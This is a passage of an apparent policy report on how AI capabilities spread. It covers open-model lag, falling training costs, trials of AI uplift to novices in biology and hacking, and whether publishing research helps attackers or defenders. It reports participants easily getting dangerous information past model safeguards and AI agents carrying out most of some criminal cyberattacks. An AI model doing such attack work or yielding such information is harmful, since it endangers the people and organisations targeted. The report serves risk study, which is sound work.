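Companies can make distillation harder by hiding the chain of thought and blocking suspicious accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. It says these obstacles could increase the lag from between three and six months to about nine months. That is a trade-press forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet show a longer lag.

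Distillation is also only part of the reason for the short lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the model's strength mainly to Z.ai's skill, because the company's founders and their colleagues at Tsinghua University have worked on the GLM series since 2021. A less experienced company might collect the same answers and get less from them.

### Running it at home

The best open-weight models need servers that few individuals own. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at what fits on one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has just under 30 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with 40 billion weights, compressed to about half a byte per weight, takes up 20 gigabytes. Working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6 gigabytes, and other software takes about 2, so the model barely fits.

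Epoch found that models of this size matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

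Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they answer. This would raise the working memory to about 15 gigabytes, so the largest of these models would no longer fit. Small models are also more likely than large ones to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. Epoch therefore thinks the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Both closed and small models have changed a great deal since August 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement.

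### How fast the compute requirement falls

Home users can wait for someone else to train a small model. A group that wants to train its own has to wait until algorithmic progress brings the compute within its budget. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen by g^t. The time until it has fallen by a factor R is therefore

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g).

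Estimates of g vary widely. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a finding by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language-model training doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which shares several authors with the Ho study, used benchmark scores instead of text prediction and estimated g at about 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16 to 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

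| Fall in compute each year | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until a thousandth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Scher asked how much compute later developers needed to match an existing capability. Those developers can learn from the outputs of the first model that had the capability and aim at the benchmarks it made famous, which its developer could not do.

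Google's Gemma 2 9B gives an idea of the size of this advantage. Released in June 2024, it scored 119.5 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, close to the 121.8 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and took about a fiftieth of the training compute by Epoch's estimates. But this fiftyfold fall in a year leaves out the compute for a larger model, whose outputs Google used for part of the smaller model's training. A group without such a model would do better to plan on a threefold or sixfold fall per year.

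The history of GPT-2 also supports caution. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000. By March 2026, several improvements to nanochat, including some found by his AI agent, had cut its training time from just over three hours to 1.8 hours. On eight H100s at $3 per chip-hour, that run costs about $43, a thousandth of what OpenAI's cost seven years earlier.

Cheaper computing explains a good part of this. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and nanochat takes about a fiftieth of that. A fiftyfold gain from better methods over seven years is a factor of only 1.75 a year. The slow rate makes sense if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the most important improvements help large models more than small ones. Progress can be much faster when many people concentrate on one target. In the GPT-2 contest, METR counted a 31-fold speed-up in less than two years on the same type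 of hardware, a factor of between six and seven a year.

Cost forecasts must also include hardware prices. Kembery also cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, or 1,000-fold in five years. A threefold annual gain from algorithms combined with a 1.3-fold annual gain from cheaper chips would produce almost exactly that rate. The projection depends on both trends continuing and on small developers gaining as much as large ones.

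### Who benefits from efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that falling costs need not close the gap between rich and poor developers. They distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* gives everyone better performance for the same money. In their illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves further, a developer with a moderate budget reaches the same capability, but by then the large investor has used the same improvements to move well beyond it.

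Recent data broadly support them. In August 2025 the best closed model, GPT-5, scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Alibaba's Qwen3, among the best open models, scored 146. By April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 had reached 152. Anyone could then download a model slightly better than GPT-5, but the gap between open and closed models had grown from about 4 points to nearly 8. On LM Arena, however, models that could run on a home computer's gaming card were catching up in 2025, improving by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the best closed models.

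Gains in training efficiency alone cannot explain how quickly followers catch up. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and the two models' error ranges overlap widely. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch acknowledges is speculative. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 3 each year, Moonshot would have needed more than two years to make up that difference. Even at a factor of 60, it would have needed seven months. Moonshot may have been more efficient than OpenAI to begin with or learned from other companies' models, or Kimi K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

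The argument by Pilz and colleagues also concerns developers who train their own models. But most people who obtained GPT-5's level of performance in 2026 did so by downloading a model that Moonshot had trained.

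## What could a non-state actor do with a published advance?

A criminal or terrorist who wants to use an AI breakthrough will, like most people, find it easier to download a model than to train one. Even with a capable model, they would have more to do before they could cause harm. A paper on AI explains how to build or improve a program, but someone who wants to steal from a company's computers or spread a disease needs many things that the paper doesn't contain.

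### From a paper to harm

A person or group must meet six conditions to cause harm with a published advance. They must want to cause harm in a way that AI would help with. They must understand what the publication makes possible. They need either the compute to train a system or a model that someone else has trained. They need specialist skill in the field where the harm will happen, such as microbiology or breaking into networks, which is quite different from skill in machine learning. They need materials for a weapon, or targets for a cyberattack or fraud. And they must avoid detection for long enough to finish.

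The chance of getting all the way is the product of the chances of completing each step, given the ones before. Suppose a group already has the intent. Say it has a 50% chance of understanding the method, a 50% chance of getting a working model, and a 10% chance at each of the other three steps. Its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025,

or one in 4,000. A publication that made the first two steps certain would raise this to one in 1,000. If the model also gave such good advice that the chance of having enough skill rose from 10% to 50%, the overall chance would be one in 200. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how many steps a publication eases, and why the remaining steps can keep the risk low. The number of groups that try matters just as much.

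Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on computers, so a model can do much of the work itself. Making a biological weapon, however, requires someone to handle living material in a laboratory.

### What each kind of publication eases

A general training method, such as Muon or looping, makes models cheaper to train. Few criminals train models, so most benefit only after a company uses the method to train one and releases the weights.

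A method for a hazardous field is more directly useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a program for making molecules less toxic, so that it searched for more toxic ones instead. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect only bacteria. The article points out that a relatively lightweight model can do such work if it has good biological data, so a shortage of chips offers less protection here than it does with language models.

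Many specialised biology programs are already public. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the best-performing programs as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 programs had any safeguards. But many AI-generated designs fail, and someone has to make and test them to find the ones that work.

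A trained open-weight model makes the most steps easier. It can explain an unfamiliar field in plain language, and it runs on the user's own machine. Sokhansanj points out that no company can watch the conversation there or enforce a refusal.

Showing that something is possible mainly helps people who already have the means to copy it, as Google did after GPT-3. For a small group, the main effect may be on intent. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

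| Step | General training method | Method for a hazardous field | Open-weight model | Demonstration without a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No effect | May suggest an idea | Little effect | May suggest an idea |
| Understanding | Only of how to train models | Much easier | Easier | Shows only that it works |
| Compute or a model | Cheaper, but still costly for large models | Often cheap already | Training already paid for | No effect |
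| Specialist skill | No effect | Some help with design | Advice in biology, much of the work in hacking | No effect |
| Materials or targets | No effect | Little effect | Can help to find targets online | No effect |
| Avoiding detection | No effect | Little effect | No provider watching | No effect |

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). This result didn't show whether a beginner with such a model could do the work by hand.

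*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial near Boston that tested how AI assistance affects novices' performance in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

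The participants had five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells and is not known to cause disease. The participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. They had to work out what to do and pick the right supplies from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

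The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). There were too few successes to tell whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

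The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices some help, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely.

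People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Five people in the trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only a search engine and videos for guidance, so the trial does not show that novices can't do this work. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, and they did the tasks separately, with some in simplified form. Of the six steps, the trial measured specialist skill but not materials or detection.

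In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations and notebooks and disagree with the many people who took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge protects us. The three work with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and did the analysis with researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before assembling anything. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished, which made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But a reanalysis found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and a method that would work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29)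 instead of 21% (12 of 56). Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who got the plan right were probably also more careful in the lab. Still, the analysis suggests that a trial of mid-2025 models may be a poor guide to current ones.

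In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different times to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this view, because more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But most participants failed at the other core tasks, even with eight weeks to practise.

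Models help much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

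No published laboratory trial of novices seems to have used 2026 models. The latest human trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested only planning. Reflection, Beam's developer, asked novices to use either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but with ten people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a large benefit to a few novices. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

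Machines may also replace some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. When the instructions contained errors, the researchers showed the model the error message and it corrected them. All three attempts worked. This was a standard procedure in a professional laboratory, and few amateurs own such a robot, but it shows that a model's instructions can be carried out without relying on a beginner's manual skill.

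### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted to bring about the end of the world. It ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. In the early 1990s its members brewed what they believed was deadly anthrax and released it in Tokyo from an office building and trucks. According to OODA Loop, the mixture clogged their sprayers, and the strain they had bought was harmless.

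The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) investigates why the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes turned out so differently. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project, and NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, says it drew on extensive interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

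This is the best-known case of a lack of tacit knowledge limiting a well-funded group, but the cult had other problems. Its leaders kept switching projects, and its scientists worked with little sleep, a poor diet and regular doses of LSD. Using a harmless strain was a mistake of knowledge that a well-informed adviser could have pointed out. A modern AI model might therefore have removed that cause of failure, but not the others. Bleek also found that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. A group that keeps trying gets more chances to learn, and its persistence helps more when each failure takes less time.

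### Criminals who use existing models

In computer crime, the evidence comes from real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers worked for profit, and others had apparent links to governments. Governments can pay for skilled staff and expensive tools, so only the profit-driven cases show what a non-state actor can do.

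The clearest of these involves ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large-scale data theft. IT Masters Mag's *Hackers usan AI Claude para ciberataques* reports that one suspected member used Claude to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did almost all the work. In another attack, the intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's systems in less than three hours.

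According to *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* in The Indian Express, Anthropic has seen lone operators and criminal groups run campaigns that once needed a team of specialists. People chose the targets and checked the results, while AI agents did much of the work in between. This makes it harder for investigators to judge an attacker's skill from the sophistication of the attack.

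The same Anthropic report describes a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development* says the group targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and built a system that rewrote its malicious software whenever security programs detected it. In November 2025 Anthropic had described Chinese spies who used Claude to automate most of an attack on about 30 organisations. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* says the attack succeeded against only a few.

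Anthropic also reported five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported work on biological weapons. Because these users were already trained, the cases provide no evidence about novices.

Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also sees only what people do with Claude. Someone who runs an open-weight model offline does not appear in any provider's report, so such reports probably understate that kind of misuse.

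Other sources agree that criminals use AI widely, but none can establish how much crime it adds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong and describes rapid growth in reported incidents. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that fraudsters clone the voices of executives and relatives with tools that are often free and need no technical expertise. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evidence from incidents is rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

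A controlled trial found much smaller effects than Anthropic's cases might suggest. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a series of hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI. The differences in how many people completed a whole attack were generally too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by getting them started and giving them a reason to continue.

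Two things may explain the difference from the criminal cases. The trial used older models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half of the participants with AI had requests refused. The criminals also knew what they were doing before they used Claude, and they let agents carry out the attack instead of asking for advice. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI still could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. Several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face five months later, so that judgement may be out of date.

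**Did any of these attacks depend on a newly published AI method?** None of the accounts above mentions one. The attackers used models that companies had already trained, often with *agent frameworks*, free programs that let a model use tools and pass work to other models. These frameworks are the closest thing in these cases to a published advance, but they spread as finished software, so nobody had to read a paper and train a new system.

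A criminal could already have used an idea from a new paper in an attack without being detected. Investigators would find it hard to trace the attack to the paper, and a company that monitors its own chatbot is unlikely to notice. Published methods also matter indirectly, because the models criminals have used were each built with dozens of them. But for now, a criminal can get much more from a model on sale or free to download than from a new paper.

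### Two forecasts

**Capability will reach very small groups.** *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) gives an early version of this argument. Nuclear weapons need money, materials and expertise that only states have been able to assemble. AI needs less of all three, and companies develop it mainly for civilian customers, so it spreads through ordinary trade. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, 99% of them between August 2016 and March 2020. The attacks show how quickly armed groups adopt a cheap civilian product once it is on sale, although drones did not depend on a published AI breakthrough.

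The argument has become stronger since 2021 because open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months, including at hacking. By April 2026, the best open-weight model had passed GPT-5, one of the models in Hong's trial, on Epoch AI's index. If the trend continues, a model that can teach everything today's closed models can will eventually run on a home computer with no safeguards. Very many people could then try, and only a few would have to succeed.

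**Some people expect the added risk to stay low** because AI doesn't make every step easier. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". A group still has to obtain materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. It also has to avoid the police for months, which is harder if it recruits people with the skills it lacks. In computing, defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The historical record also supports this view, since Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001.

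These positions differ partly because they cover different periods. The evidence so far fits the second fairly well for biology but less well for hacking, where criminals already save a great deal of skilled labour. Neither the 2025 trial nor the lack of attacks can show what happens when models give correct advice almost every time.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful single test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in such a repeat with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The first position would also gain support if novices could complete a whole project, including setting up the laboratory, or if police found a small group without trained scientists making real progress with a downloaded model. In hacking,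 it would gain support if lone beginners succeeded against well-defended targets.

The second position would gain support if larger trials with strong models still found an effect of about 1.4, particularly if participants received good advice but failed because of poor technique. It would also gain support if anyone could download such models for several years and no new kinds of people attempted serious attacks, or if evidence showed that those who do try are mostly experts already.

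Little is known about how much AI helps people who already have biology training. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, but someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and notice a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a debate over whether AI mainly helps such people or enables novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot trials with experts to begin now, and warns that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

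## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

People who maintain software, run a bank's network or screen orders for DNA can also read AI papers, and some of them will use what they learn to prepare for attacks. Publication makes misuse less likely if these defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Defenders have usually gained more when flaws in ordinary software were published, but the balance varies more for AI research, mainly because some kinds of misuse have no easy fix.

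### What the balance depends on

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. It was a response to the argument over the release of GPT-2. OpenAI had described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also used ideas from that field. For example, a University of Washington team published the code for Grover, a model built to generate fake news, because they thought that people who understood the attack could prepare for it.

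For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with *counterfactual possession*, which means that attackers would get the knowledge even without the paper, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing of it from other attackers. Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't count this, since almost any researcher could make the same argument. They want authors to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

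How much publication helps attackers also depends on whether they follow research and on how much money, equipment and other knowledge they would still need to apply it. Sometimes they can use defensive research to attack, as when a detector's design shows them how to avoid detection.

A paper makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the authors release. A deep insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

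Defenders may also have the knowledge already or be unable to use it. If the misuse is obvious, they learn nothing from a warning. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to roll out. For example, a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but a better lock has to be installed on each door.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper could make misuse somewhat more likely and still be worth publishing.

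### Why software is an unusual case

Software flaws meet almost all the conditions that favor disclosure. Someone else will probably find the same flaw. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Security researchers therefore usually warn the vendor first and publish later.

In most other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

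Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because AI systems imitate people and can exploit social habits that no vendor can patch. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would raise false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector by discarding the output it recognises. When Grover's developers tried this with generated articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

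Counterfactual possession may also favour secrecy, because the defender is often a company like Facebook, whose own AI researchers could discover the idea without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They relied on argument and examples and did not count cases, so nobody knows how large the fraction is.

Since then, AI has also weakened the case for disclosure in software itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it is disclosed. AI has given defenders new tools too. In a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%.

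Those repairs may not last. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 separate tests of a patch, but they still cast doubt on the assumption that patching a flaw is enough to stop an attacker.

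### Two invented papers

Suppose one paper describes an optimiser that halves the compute needed to train any language model, and another describes how an existing model can find software flaws much faster than current tools can.

| Factor | Optimiser | Flaw-finding method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Few would invent it | Some would, since many people hunt for flaws |
| Can they apply it? | Rarely, because few train models | Often, with a downloaded model |
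| What do defenders gain? | Cheaper models, but no particular protection | A chance to search their own code |
| Does a fix exist? | None for cheaper training as such | Yes, for most individual flaws |
| Can the fix spread? | Does not apply | Quickly to phones, slowly or never to old equipment |

The people in the Goldilocks zone for the optimiser are medium-sized AI developers, so its direct effect on crime is small. Its main effect is to bring forward the date when such a developer can train, and perhaps release, a model with some dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability was already falling threefold each year, a further halving saves

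ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. Richer developers would usually get there first, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains, and could use the interval to warn others and prepare defences. The security value of that interval depends on whether they look for the danger and tell anyone about it.

Days matter with the flaw-finding method. Suppose attackers need 10 days to start using it, and the maintainers of a popular program need 50 days to protect most users: 5 to search their code, 15 to write and test repairs, and 30 more for most users to install them. If everyone starts on the day of publication, attackers can use the method for 40 days before most users are protected.

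Now suppose the authors give the maintainers the method 45 days before publication. If attackers had to wait until then, most users should be safe five days before the first attack. But the repairs go out on day 20, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If that also takes them 10 days, they can attack from day 30 until day 50, half as long as they could without the head start.

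Secrecy works better than publication only if attackers would not find the method themselves. If a criminal group is the only one to discover it, the group can use it until somebody notices the attacks, and until then the maintainers have no reason to hurry repairs. Telling defenders first and everyone else later is probably the best choice for this paper. Early access to the optimiser would achieve little, because defenders have nothing specific to repair.

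*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study, also finds that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Defenders patch faster but still discover flaws too slowly, so the expected number of attacks grows without limit. A published flaw-finding method could speed up discovery if defenders adopt it.

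Defenders may be slow to adopt published AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI tools have no standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers can use a tool even if it often fails. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), people who maintain software already spend hours or days on false reports that a model can write in seconds. Researchers who build AI hacking tools mostly say that they publish to prepare defenders, and often add that their prototypes are too weak for real crime, which becomes less true as the underlying models improve.

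Warnings do not always produce fixes. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that papers on attacking AI systems themselves outnumbered papers on defending them by 1.24 to 1 among the studies cited by one set of surveys, and by an average of 2.15 to 1 in another set. Zhang does not claim that the numbers should be equal, and one good defence can counter many attacks.

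### The case for openness

People who agree on how dangerous a paper is can still disagree about publishing it. In a 2019 conference poster, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya trace this disagreement to different beliefs about how much harm misuse and secrecy each do, whether withholding research works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who fears misuse may still oppose secrecy because they think it won't work.

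Secrecy also has drawbacks that the framework leaves out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several benefits of releasing weights. Outsiders can examine an open model directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier studies impossible to reproduce. Some safety researchers need the weights because they look inside the model or study behaviour that a closed service would block. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one for themselves.

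Openness also spreads power. With a closed model, one company decides what the model may say to everyone, and the many products that may depend on it share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a huge number of computers because so many used Intel or ARM processors.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues for involving outsiders in safety work especially, because developers soon find out if their system doesn't work but can fool themselves for much longer about whether it is safe. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' biases and have less commercial reason to care only about performance.

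These are strong arguments, but openness makes outside checking possible without ensuring that it happens. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Such checks may be less rare than this suggests, because Navaie coded the small pilot sample alone and the 95% interval for the share of papers citing one runs up to 27.8%. Some studies also need more than a model's weights. Researchers who want to trace a bias to its source need the training data, which few developers release.

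### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues also offer the best-known argument that people exaggerate the danger of open models. They focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, older software or search engines already pose. They say an analyst should identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of added risk, consider how defences might improve, and state the remaining assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out part of this analysis. They say that those studies did not show an added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

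In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing tools. For automated discovery of software flaws, this risk seemed low. Attackers had used automatic tools for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could use the same models and knew their own systems better. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be adapted to a particular person and run on a phone, and no defence worked well.

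The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, meaning how much harm a release would add. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than before because it could do little to limit harm once the weights were out.

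The best reply to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 5% to some risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field accounts for this accumulation, but it gives a lone developer little guidance when others will publish regardless, a problem related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Marginal risk is the better measure of what one release does, but a rule for all developers has to consider the total.

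The comparison also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that testing a model on the day of release cannot settle how much harm it will do later, because users may remove its safeguards by further training. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically. Those assumptions are harder to rely on now that criminals use AI agents for much of the work in an attack, although the clearest cases involved a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

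### Openness and the race between developers

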